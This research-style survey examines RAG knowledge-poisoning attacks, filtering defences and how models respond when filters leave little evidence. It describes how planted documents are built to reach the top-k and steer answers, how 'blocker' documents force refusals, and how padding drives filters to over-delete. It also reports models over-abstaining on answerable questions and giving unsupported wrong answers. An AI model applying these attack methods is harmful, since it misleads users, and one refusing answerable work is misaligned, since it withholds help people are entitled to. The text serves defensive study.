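# When security filtering leaves a retrieval-augmented model without evidence, and whether adding documents restores its answers

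## How can a defence leave a retrieval-augmented model with no evidence?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search for that question, as well as what it learned in training. Developers adopted it because training data has gaps and goes out of date, and a model that lacks a fact will often give a false one. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use it.

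The method also lets anyone who can write to the document collection influence the answer. An attacker who adds a few false documents can steer the model towards a false answer. The most common defence removes suspicious documents after the search, before the model reads them. This can stop the attack but still leave the user without an answer, because the model may have little or nothing left to read.

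### One question through the pipeline

A RAG system has a corpus (the document collection), a retriever and a language model. Much of the research on attacks uses the same three question sets, each with its own corpus. The corpus for Natural Questions (NQ) has about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, has 5.2 million texts, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million from the web.

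The retriever decides which of these texts the model gets to see. As Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe the standard design, an encoder turns the question and every document into vectors called embeddings, and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. For a question Q and a document T, the retriever computes a score

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T)),

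where f is the encoder and Sim is a similarity measure, usually the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It then returns the k documents with the highest scores, the "top-k". In these experiments k is often 5.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The retriever embeds the question, compares it with every text in the corpus and returns the five nearest. In a corpus that no one has tampered with, these would probably be articles about the company and its management. The system puts the five texts and the question into a prompt. In their prompt, Zou and colleagues instruct the model to give a short answer based on the texts, or to reply "I don't know" if it cannot find one. From these texts, the model answers "Sam Altman".

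The model received five texts out of millions. Whether those five are good or bad, the rest of the corpus doesn't affect its answer to this question.

### How false documents reach the model

*PoisonedRAG* was the first attack built on this fact, and later work still uses its set-up. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can't read the corpus, query the model or alter it, and can only add a few texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages or publishing a website that the system will later index. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also has the retriever's parameters.

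A planted text has to get into the retriever's top-k and then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues gave each job to a separate part of the text. One part resembles the question closely enough for the retriever to rank the text near the top. The other is a short, fluent passage that states the false answer as fact. On NQ, texts with only the retrieval part filled the top five but produced the attacker's answer for just 3% of questions.

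The attackers planted five such texts per question, and k was also set to 5. On average, poisoned documents filled 96% of the top five places on NQ, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO. The default reader, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions, a share called the attack success rate (ASR). Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of those questions correctly, so a full recovery would have to reach roughly those levels.

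The share of planted texts in the top-k matters more than their share of the corpus, which can be as small as five in 2.7 million. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) planted three texts per NQ question and found at least one in the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three appeared there in 52.9% of cases, giving the attacker a majority of the texts the model read.

These problems also affect models newer than those of 2024. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an attack that avoids copying the question into the planted text. Its attack success rate, averaged across a range of defences, was 61.80% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

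### Why a better filter can leave less

Defenders can intervene at several points in the pipeline. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes filters that screen each retrieved document when a question is asked as the dominant published defence. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes such a filter as an extra phase between retrieval and generation that removes texts with adversarial traits and passes the rest to the model.

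A filter can remove every retrieved document without making a mistake. If all five retrieved documents are poisoned, as they nearly always were in the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, a perfect filter deletes all five and leaves the model with no evidence. The corpus still contains clean documents, but they rank sixth or lower, so the retriever didn't fetch them.

When all five retrieved documents are poisoned, a better filter is more likely to leave the model with no evidence. If a filter catches each poisoned document with probability d, independently of the others, it deletes all five with probability d⁵. That is about 17% for a filter that catches 70% of poisoned documents, 59% for one that catches 90%, and 95% for one that catches 99%.

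If fewer of the five documents are poisoned, some useful documents can remain after filtering, but not many. With three poisoned, at most two can remain. The table lists this maximum alongside the ASR that Zou and colleagues measured on NQ with no filter, when they controlled how many of the five documents were poisoned.

| Poisoned documents in the top 5 | Most useful documents a perfect filter can leave | ASR with no filter (NQ) |
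|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

The right-hand column shows why defenders set filters to delete aggressively. A single poisoned document among four clean ones was enough for the attacker to succeed on nearly half the questions. But a filter strict enough to catch the last poisoned document will usually delete some clean ones too, and then the middle column is an overestimate. In an extreme case reported by Jung and colleagues, a defence called TrustRAG deleted 91.48% of the retrieved documents when there was no attack.

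### Empty results and thin results

Security filtering can leave an empty result, in which no document survives, or a thin result, in which the surviving documents don't contain enough to answer the question. A minimum-relevance threshold or an access rule that hides documents from certain users can also empty a result.

Software can detect an empty result by counting the documents, but a result with only a few documents left can look normal. For example, the defence in *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents, groups them by similarity and deletes the group that looks most like a coordinated attack. When asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, it retrieved five poisoned documents naming Montgomery County, four honest ones supporting the correct answer, Lehigh County, and a page of apartment listings. The poisoned and honest documents were so similar in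 subject that the filter put all nine in one group and deleted it, leaving the model with only the apartment listings.

The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from its training. This answer counts as a success in the accuracy figures, even though the evidence for it was gone.

Some defences search again when no documents survive filtering, but not when only a few do. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, which retrieves N documents, where N is larger than k, and filters them. If more than k survive, it keeps the best k. If none survive, it searches again with a larger N, for example twice as large. If between one and k survive, it passes them all to the model, so if only a page of apartment listings survived, the model would receive that page alone.

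This matters because thin results seem to be much more common than empty ones when the attacker doesn't fill the whole top-k. Li and colleagues' filter, CoordGuard, removed an average of 2.4 to 2.5 documents out of five, and it removed all five in under 0.2% of queries. Their attacker planted only three texts, so the filter had to delete at least two legitimate documents as well to leave nothing. With five planted texts, the balance between thin and empty results would probably be quite different.

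The number of documents that survive filtering also doesn't measure whether they are useful. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five poisoned documents per question and used a retriever that combines keyword search with a semantic method. They checked whether the top ten results for each attacked question contained a poisoned document and whether they contained a document that human judges had marked as relevant. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, every top ten contained poison, and 45.3% contained no relevant document. So on nearly half of the questions, a perfect filter would leave about five harmless documents, none of them judged relevant.

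The attack caused only part of this. On the clean corpus, the same retriever found no relevant document for about 34% of the questions. The human judgements are also incomplete, so a few of the "irrelevant" documents may contain an answer. Still, the attack pushed relevant documents out of the top ten for roughly another 12% of questions, and deleting documents can't bring them back. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the top ten for 8.4% of attacked questions contained neither poison for the filter to delete nor evidence for the model to use.

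### What the measurements count

Three measures come up constantly, and experiments differ in how they count each of them.

ASR is the share of questions on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues use substring matching, which counts a success when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. This can miscount replies. One reply attributed *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer, but it still counted as a success. When the researchers checked replies by hand on NQ, however, the ASR for the basic attack changed by no more than five percentage points for any of the five models. Studies also differ in which questions they include. Jiao and colleagues divide by all the questions in the test, while the main figure in Li and colleagues covers only questions where at least one poisoned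 document reached the top five.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Jiao and colleagues and Li and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the right answer as a substring, so a reply that names the right answer and the attacker's can count towards both accuracy and ASR. Jung and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge the replies. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

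The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a filter deletes by mistake. Jiao and colleagues call it the clean filtering rate, and theirs was at most 10% in the main attack experiments. An average that low can still include cases like Macungie, where the filter deleted four of the five harmless documents. The rate also depends on how strict the filter is, so *Ranking Is Not Deciding* argues for reporting it at the threshold the operator uses.

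A fall in ASR does not necessarily mean that the model has gone back to answering correctly. It may instead decline to answer (abstention) or give a different wrong answer (drift). For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question has zero ASR and zero accuracy.

In the CoordGuard results, filtering stopped most of the successful attacks but restored very little of the benefit of retrieval. On attacked NQ questions, the filter cut ASR from 0.576 to 0.167, but accuracy rose only from 0.158 to 0.200. The same model scored 0.155 with no documents, and the undefended system scored 0.328 on a clean corpus.

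Li and colleagues report that, of the questions the attack had hijacked, 21.0% got the correct answer after filtering, 12.2% kept the attacker's answer, and 60.8% got an answer that was neither. This breakdown suggests that users would mostly get a third answer, although Li and colleagues rightly point to the gain in accuracy as a sign that the filter does more than that.

The gap can also go unnoticed when two defences have similar ASRs. In a HotpotQA test with three poisoned documents per question, Jiao and colleagues applied their filter to the top five documents and got an ASR of 8% and an accuracy of 60%. Their full system, which starts from the top ten and also removes near-duplicates, had an ASR of 3% and an accuracy of 86%. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that what the model has left to read matters a great deal.

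### Ways to put documents back

If deletion leaves too little, the obvious response is to add something. There are three main ways to do it:

- Expansion before filtering: the system retrieves more than k documents at the start, so that enough remain after the filter has done its work. GuardRAG and RAGuard both do this.
- Refill: the system filters first and then puts new documents from the corpus into the empty slots. Li and colleagues test a version of this, which takes documents from lower down the ranking.
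- Outside supplement: the system brings in evidence that was not in the corpus, such as web search results or texts that the operator writes.

The literature often uses the term "knowledge expansion" for these defences, but its meaning varies. Zou and colleagues coined it for retrieving a larger top-k, without a filter, in the hope that honest documents would outnumber the planted ones. Even at k = 50, this weakened the attack but didn't stop it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) keeps that meaning and writes KE-50 for a system that retrieves 50 texts. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), "correct knowledge expansion" means that the defender adds texts stating the right answer to the corpus, so the defender must already know the right answer and which questions are under attack. *CtrlRAG* (2025) describes a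 dynamic version, in which the system compares the model's answer from memory with its answer from the retrieved texts and widens the search in rounds while the two disagree.

These methods have different weaknesses. A larger top-k gives the model more legitimate text but doesn't remove the poisoned text. Adding correct texts to the corpus depends on the operator's knowledge, and the dynamic version depends on the model's memory being good enough to detect a problem. "Knowledge expansion" can cover all the ways of adding documents to make up for poisoned or deleted ones, but evidence that one works does not show that the others do.

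## How often do filters delete too much, and why?

Most filters delete some harmless documents along with the poisoned ones, because an effective poisoned document, like a useful harmless one, is about the question and states an answer to it.

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a small language model drafts an answer from each retrieved text. A filter then counts how often words similar to those in the question and the draft appear in the text, and divides by the number of different words in the text. Planted texts tend to score high because attackers pack them with such words. But a short, clean passage that answers the question directly may also score high, so a strict threshold can delete it.

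Other filters compare the retrieved documents with each other and treat groups of very similar texts as suspicious, because an attacker usually plants several texts that make the same false claim. Genuine texts about the same fact can also be very similar, so the filter may delete evidence the model needs.

### TrustRAG: deleting a cluster

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, start from the way attackers write their texts. They typically generate all the texts for one question with the same language model and tune them towards the same question, so the embeddings end up close together. The first stage of the defence uses this as follows:

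1. It computes an embedding for each retrieved text.
2. It splits the texts into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance.
3. It checks how alike the texts within a cluster are. One measure is cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.85. The other is ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, with a threshold of 0.25.
4. It deletes a cluster that looks too uniform and passes on the rest.

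The wording check is important because k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is an attack. When Zhou and colleagues switched the check off and planted no malicious texts, the stage deleted 47% of the harmless texts on NQ, 48% on MS MARCO and 51% on HotpotQA. With the check on, it deleted 15%, 29% and 18%.

However, a single planted text usually gets through because it shares a cluster with legitimate texts that are worded differently. Zhou and colleagues leave such texts to a second stage, which draws on the model's own memory. With one planted text per NQ question, the first stage alone cut the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B from 73% with no defense to 50%. With two planted texts, it cut the ASR from 93% to 2%.

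According to *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), TrustRAG unrealistically assumes that malicious documents form a separate cluster. The Macungie example supports this criticism, although it involved a different filter.

### CoordGuard: deleting a linked group

CoordGuard, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for passages that resemble both each other and the question. For every pair of retrieved passages i and j, it computes an affinity

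W[i, j] = S[i, j] × min(s[i], s[j]).

Here S[i, j] is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of passages i and j, and s[i] and s[j] are the cosine similarities between each passage's embedding and the question's. The "min" takes the smaller of s[i] and s[j], so a pair gets a high affinity only if both passages are similar to the question.

For example, suppose two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. If both have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, their affinity is 0.72. If one has a similarity of only 0.3 to the question, their affinity drops to 0.27.

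CoordGuard then compares each pair's affinity with those of the other pairs for the same question. It subtracts the median affinity and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of an affinity from the median. It links the two passages if the result is greater than 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through other passages, form a group.

CoordGuard scores each group by multiplying the average similarity between its members, their average similarity to the question, and log(1 + the number of members). In "always-filter" mode, it deletes the highest-scoring group whenever any group exists. In "gated" mode, it deletes that group only if its score is unusually high compared with the scores for questions that no one has attacked.

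The linking rule nearly always produces a group to delete. Five passages make ten pairs, and about half of these will be more than one MAD from the median. Unless all of those are below the median, the rule links at least one pair. This happens with clean passages as well as poisoned ones, because the rule only compares the pairs with each other to find those that stand out.

### What CoordGuard removes

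In always-filter mode, CoordGuard intervened on 92% of poisoned questions and 90% of benign ones. It removed about half of the passages on average. Because it deletes only one group of passages, it often left just a few but very rarely left none.

The half of the passages that remained often didn't contain the answer. On a clean corpus with no attacks, always applying the filter cut accuracy from 0.328 to 0.192. The model scored 0.155 with no documents at all, so the filter removed nearly four-fifths of the accuracy gained from retrieval.

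Of the benign questions that the filter harmed, 80% depended on a single source, and the filter deleted that source's passages as a group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates first wouldn't have helped much. On HotpotQA, accuracy on clean questions fell by only 1.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the honest evidence is arranged in each dataset.

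They also compared CoordGuard with other ways of deleting the same number of passages per question:

| What the system deletes | Accuracy on clean NQ questions | ASR on attacked questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard's chosen group | 0.192 | 0.138 |
| Random passages | 0.246 | 0.469 |
| The least relevant passages | 0.329 | 0.571 |

Deleting the least relevant passages did not reduce accuracy, but it did almost nothing to stop the attack. CoordGuard stopped most of the attacks but harmed answers to clean questions more than random deletion did. This suggests that which passages a filter deletes matters more than how many. Poisoned passages have to be highly relevant to be retrieved, so a filter that targets them will tend to delete the most useful clean passages too.

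The gated mode deletes less but lets more attacks through. With the same embedding model in both modes, gating raised clean accuracy from 0.254 to 0.315 and attack success rate from 0.211 to 0.331. It's hard to delete less without letting more attacks through because the scores of attacked and benign questions overlap. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen attacked question outscored a randomly chosen benign one only 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

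Retrieving more passages doesn't make the filter more selective either. When Li and colleagues retrieved 20 passages instead of five, always-filtering removed an average of 15.8. Clean accuracy was 0.121, compared with 0.204 for the undefended system in the same run.

### Deleting the wrong group

Some defences instead assume that documents which agree with each other are probably reliable. These defences can fail badly when the attacker's documents are the ones that agree.

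SeCon-RAG splits the retrieved documents into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. In the test by Li and colleagues, that cluster tended to be the attacker's documents. The attack success rate was 0.407 for SeCon-RAG and 0.153 for CoordGuard.

*ReliabilityRAG* keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tested a reimplementation of this filter on questions from NQ, with five planted texts per question. The filter deleted 46% of the harmless documents and missed 94% of the poisoned ones. Filtering like this can leave a system with few documents, most of them poisoned.

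### How high is TrustRAG's false positive rate?

Published estimates of TrustRAG's false positive rate vary widely. The highest come from Cheng and colleagues, who developed the rival defence RAGuard. They ran four kinds of attack on three datasets and found that TrustRAG deleted between 52% and 74% of the harmless texts.

| Who measured it | Attack | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
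| Zhou and colleagues (TrustRAG's developers) | None | 15% | 29% | 18% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 to 4 planted texts per question | 8–14% | 12–28% | 9–20% |
| Cheng and colleagues (RAGuard's developers) | None | 21% | 47% | 33% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four kinds of attack | 52–56% | 64–67% | 67–74% |
| *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (third party) | 5 planted texts per question | 10–12% | not tested | not tested |

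The third-party figure is valuable because both sets of developers have a stake in the result. It comes from TrustRAG's released code for the first stage and is close to what Zhou and colleagues found on NQ.

Part of the gap may come from what each team counted. Cheng and colleagues describe TrustRAG as clustering the texts and then using an internal assessment to remove more of them, so their rates may include deletions by the second stage. In that stage, the model is instructed to exclude irrelevant documents as well as suspicious ones, which would raise the count of harmless texts deleted. If their rates do include these deletions, their figure is a better guide to how little the full system leaves than the lower figures, which better reflect the clustering stage.

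The rate also depends heavily on the corpus. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tested its own version of the clustering stage on four corpora and found false positive rates of 1.4% on medical abstracts, about 15% on both general-knowledge texts and legal contracts, and 66.5% on financial reports. TrustRAG uses the same fixed thresholds for every corpus, and passages from financial reports probably resemble each other much more than medical abstracts do.

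Filters that delete groups of documents can have low false positive rates. Jiao and colleagues report that GuardRAG kept its rate low while deleting at least 95% of the poisoned documents on average. But operators often have no such figure. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, and 12 of them gave no false positive rate for the threshold they used.

### From false positives to empty results

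Suppose a filter removes every poisoned document but also deletes each harmless one with probability f, its false positive rate, independently of the others. If b harmless documents are retrieved, the probability that no documents remain is f^b.

With f = 0.55, roughly what Cheng and colleagues measured for TrustRAG on NQ, and b = 2, this is 0.55² ≈ 0.30, so the model would have no documents for about 30% of such questions. It would have one document for about 50% and both for about 20%.

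| Harmless documents retrieved (b) | f = 0.12 | f = 0.55 | f = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 55% | 74% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 30% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 17% | 41% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 9% | 30% |

The independence assumption is most plausible for filters that judge each document separately. In one of the defences that Jung and colleagues tested, a language model reads each document on its own and accepts it only if it is highly relevant and completely safe. Even then, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because documents about the same subject may trigger the same mistake.

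Filters that delete whole groups violate the assumption that documents are deleted independently. If two harmless documents are always in the same group, the filter deletes both or neither, so when each has a 55% chance of deletion (f = 0.55), both disappear 55% of the time. If they tend to be in different groups and the filter deletes only one group, it will rarely delete both. In general, at f = 0.55, the chance of losing both can be anywhere from 10% to 55%.

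The formula greatly overestimates how often CoordGuard deletes every passage. CoordGuard deletes nearly half of the five passages, so f is about 0.49, and f⁵ predicts an empty result for about 3% of benign questions. The actual figure was under 0.2%. However, passages that support the same answer are likely to be in the same group, so the chance of losing all the useful evidence is much higher than the chance of losing all five passages.

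The formula also covers only one way to get an empty result. In the third-party test of TrustRAG's released code, the system retrieved five texts for each of 100 NQ questions, and the filter returned an empty context for 84 of them. False positives contributed very little, since only about 21 of the 500 retrieved texts were harmless and the filter deleted about two of those. For 86 of the questions, all five texts were poisoned.

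How often results are empty depends largely on how much of the top-k the attacker fills. Li and colleagues planted three texts per question, while the TrustRAG test used five, each beginning with a copy of the question. When *Ranking Is Not Deciding* removed that copy, an average of 2.4 planted texts reached the top five, and they took all five places for 14 of the 100 questions.

### Can an attacker aim for an empty result?

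An attacker who wants to hide a safety warning or make a rival's product useless may only need to stop the model from answering, rather than make it give a particular wrong answer. The two main ways to attempt this are causing the filter to delete legitimate documents and planting documents that make the model refuse.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* lists getting harmless documents blocked among an attacker's possible goals, but most tests of adaptive attackers cover other goals. Li and colleagues tried several attacks designed with CoordGuard in mind, all aimed at getting a false answer past the filter.

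There is some indirect evidence that attackers could make filters delete too much. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* padded planted medical texts with ordinary medical prose to test whether filters relied on document length. One filter, RAGDefender, estimates how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned and deletes that many, choosing the ones most similar to each other. With the padding, its false positive rate rose from 5.5% to 59.9%, and it also missed 40% of the poison. The experiment wasn't designed to cause over-deletion, so a deliberate attack could plausibly do more damage.

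The evidence for refusal attacks is more direct. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted "blocker" document could make a system refuse to answer a chosen question. One version required only the ability to send the system questions, but its documents were easy to detect. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes three kinds of blocker. The first contains an explicit instruction to refuse, the second is written by another language model to lead to a refusal, and the third is repeatedly adjusted to bring the system's reply closer to a chosen refusal.

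Filters can catch blockers. When Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, blockers succeeded on 20% to 23% of questions without a defence and on 0% to 2% with both stages of TrustRAG.

But a filter can help the attacker by deleting harmless texts too. When Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG against blockers, it removed all of them, but it also deleted 56% of the harmless texts on NQ and 74% on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 64.6% with one on NQ, and from 86.5% to 75.8% on HotpotQA, even though TrustRAG had removed every blocker. Zhou and colleagues found much higher accuracy under this kind of attack on NQ, at 80% to 85%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

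Newer attacks are harder to filter. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that exploits how safety training makes different models refuse similar things, so one blocker can work on more than one model. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes an attack that causes "soft failures", which are unhelpful replies that don't openly refuse. Filters that look for unnatural text did badly against this second attack. On HotpotQA, any practical threshold would also have deleted many harmless documents. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the planted documents read more naturally than the harmless ones, so such a filter would tend to delete the harmless ones first.

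A defence can also withhold many answers without an attacker causing it to. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules. One layer removed every document that wasn't on the operator's approved list, so none of the planted texts reached the model. Another checked each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited and withheld the answer if it couldn't confirm a sentence.

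With all layers on, the attack success rate was zero, but the system withheld its answer on 76% of questions, including 73% of those with no poison. Each time it withheld an answer, the checker had failed to find support for a sentence, and it never found a contradiction.

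## What does the model do when the evidence is gone?

When a filter leaves little or nothing to read, the model still has to respond. Suppose a user asks "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the filter has deleted every article about the company's management. There are four main possibilities:

- The model gives the right answer from memory, as in the Macungie case.
- It gives a wrong answer from memory, perhaps because its training data is out of date.
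- It builds a wrong answer from leftover text, for example by taking a name from an article about another company.
- It abstains.

ASR doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. The outcome users get depends mostly on what the model learned in training, what text remains after filtering, and whether the prompt allows the model to decline to answer.

### Some text can be worse than none

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough to answer the question. It defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, meaning one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, and as insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

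Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage placing the room at CERN is sufficient to answer it, but one explaining what a 404 error means and what causes it is relevant without being sufficient. When filtering leaves only a few passages, they often have the same problem.

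A sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allow this because a deployed system has no answer key to check against. A single poisoned document can therefore make a context sufficient.

To label contexts at scale, they first labelled 115 question-and-context pairs by hand and tested automatic raters on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, got 93% right. They used it to sort questions from HotpotQA, Musique (questions that combine several facts) and FreshQA (questions whose answers change over time).

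Models abstained less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is good because retrieval lets a model answer more questions correctly, but wrong answers can increase too. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

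That suggests retrieving nothing may be safer than retrieving too little, although the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The no-context figure appears to cover all the questions, while the other covers only those where retrieval had failed, which are likely to be harder.

The 115 hand-labelled pairs give a less alarming picture. In 52 of them the context was insufficient, and all five models abstained more often than they answered wrongly:

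| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Each of the 52 questions accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Even so, 15% to 40% wrong answers is a high rate for a system that could have declined to answer.

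On the larger datasets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Memory and lucky guesses on yes/no questions explain much of this. The models also correctly answered some questions that they had got wrong without any documents. Insufficient text can still help by clearing up an ambiguity or supplying one missing fact.

A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict wrong answers, and had the system abstain when the risk was too high. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma answered, this increased the share of correct answers by up to 2–10%.

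Training a model to abstain was less successful. After Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 20% of the answers, its abstention rate on Musique fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

### Do newer models admit the gap?

Some of the 2024 findings don't carry over to newer models. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after March 2025. The models could search only older pages of the game's wiki, so the search returned related text without the fact needed to answer, which is close to a thin result.

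Retrieving five passages made models more likely to respond that they lacked the answer. The increase was significant in 38 of 40 configurations, each a model with its "thinking" mode on or off. Joren and colleagues' result may differ because their questions had answers that a model might have learned, while the Minecraft questions were about things that most of the models could not have learned. Related text may also make a missing answer easier to detect. For a question about copper horse armor, the search returned pages listing leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer.

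Asked the same question, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and therefore provided 0 armor points. The correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention. This is a problem for a filtered system because the filter may have deleted the page that shows the item exists.

Newer and larger models were not reliably better at admitting a gap. Neither release date nor size had a significant association with it.

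Searching again can make a model's responses less likely to flag missing evidence. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, and the share of responses that did so fell significantly in 30 of 40 configurations. Average accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

Google has nevertheless built a product around repeated search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the context is sufficient and, if not, searches for what is missing. It answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a test that requires several steps of research. The corpus for that test contained the evidence, whereas the Minecraft corpus did not. After filtering, an operator may not know whether the corpus still contains the evidence.

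Models can also decline to answer too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 failed 25.9% of the main test questions by abstaining when it had enough information to answer. GPT-5 did this on 6.5% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.6%. Many models in the same benchmark still gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient.

Most of these tests give each question a single score, but sparse retrieval results may cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines this case, in which the model should answer one part and decline another. A single label of "answered" or "abstained" would not show that a model got the first part right and invented the rest.

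### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to abstain if it lacks evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from NQ and HotpotQA. The models saw the same questions with different sets of five passages:

- Supportive: all five passages contain the answer.
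- Degraded: three contain the answer, and two are related but don't.
- Missing: all five are related, but none contains the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

Setiawan made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer in a genuine passage with something similar. For a question about who sang a song, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer, and the rest stayed the same. This produced a usable passage for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

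Setiawan compared five policies. Three were prompts, and two also compared the evidence with an answer the model gave from memory. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged across models and datasets. The models should have answered when the passages were supportive and abstained when they were misleading.

| Policy | Answered with misleading passages | Answered with supportive passages |
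|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages, with no rule about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the passages don't contain enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason step by step about sufficiency, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if any passage contradicts a confident answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

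When evidence was missing, models given the explicit rule answered at most 1% of questions. Without the rule, they usually answered under 4%, although Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% on NQ. The set-up probably helped them abstain, because every reply had to include a decision to "answer" or "abstain".

The same rule did much worse with misleading passages. The models answered 13.6% to 74.3% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or number, and 3% were correct.

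The difference arises because the rule depends on whether the passages contain enough information, and a misleading passage does, even though that information is wrong. Asking the model to reason for longer about sufficiency doesn't fix this. Joren and colleagues deliberately left the same gap open in their definition.

Comparing the passages with the model's memory catches more false claims, but how well this works depends on how good the memory is. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so there was usually nothing to compare the passages with. Declining to answer whenever the answer from the passages differed from the answer from memory also rejected about half the correct answers that the simple abstention rule had allowed with supportive passages.

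A filter creates the misleading condition when it deletes the honest documents and misses one poisoned document. If it deletes all the poisoned documents and leaves only harmless but useless ones, it creates the missing condition, where a simple instruction to abstain could work well. So the value of an abstention prompt depends on how good the filter is at catching every poisoned document. Setiawan didn't test large models, which might do better. But Setiawan reports that refusal accuracy was below 50% on questions with multiple documents in *RefusalBench* (2025), which covered more than 30 model variants, including leading ones.

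### What is memory worth?

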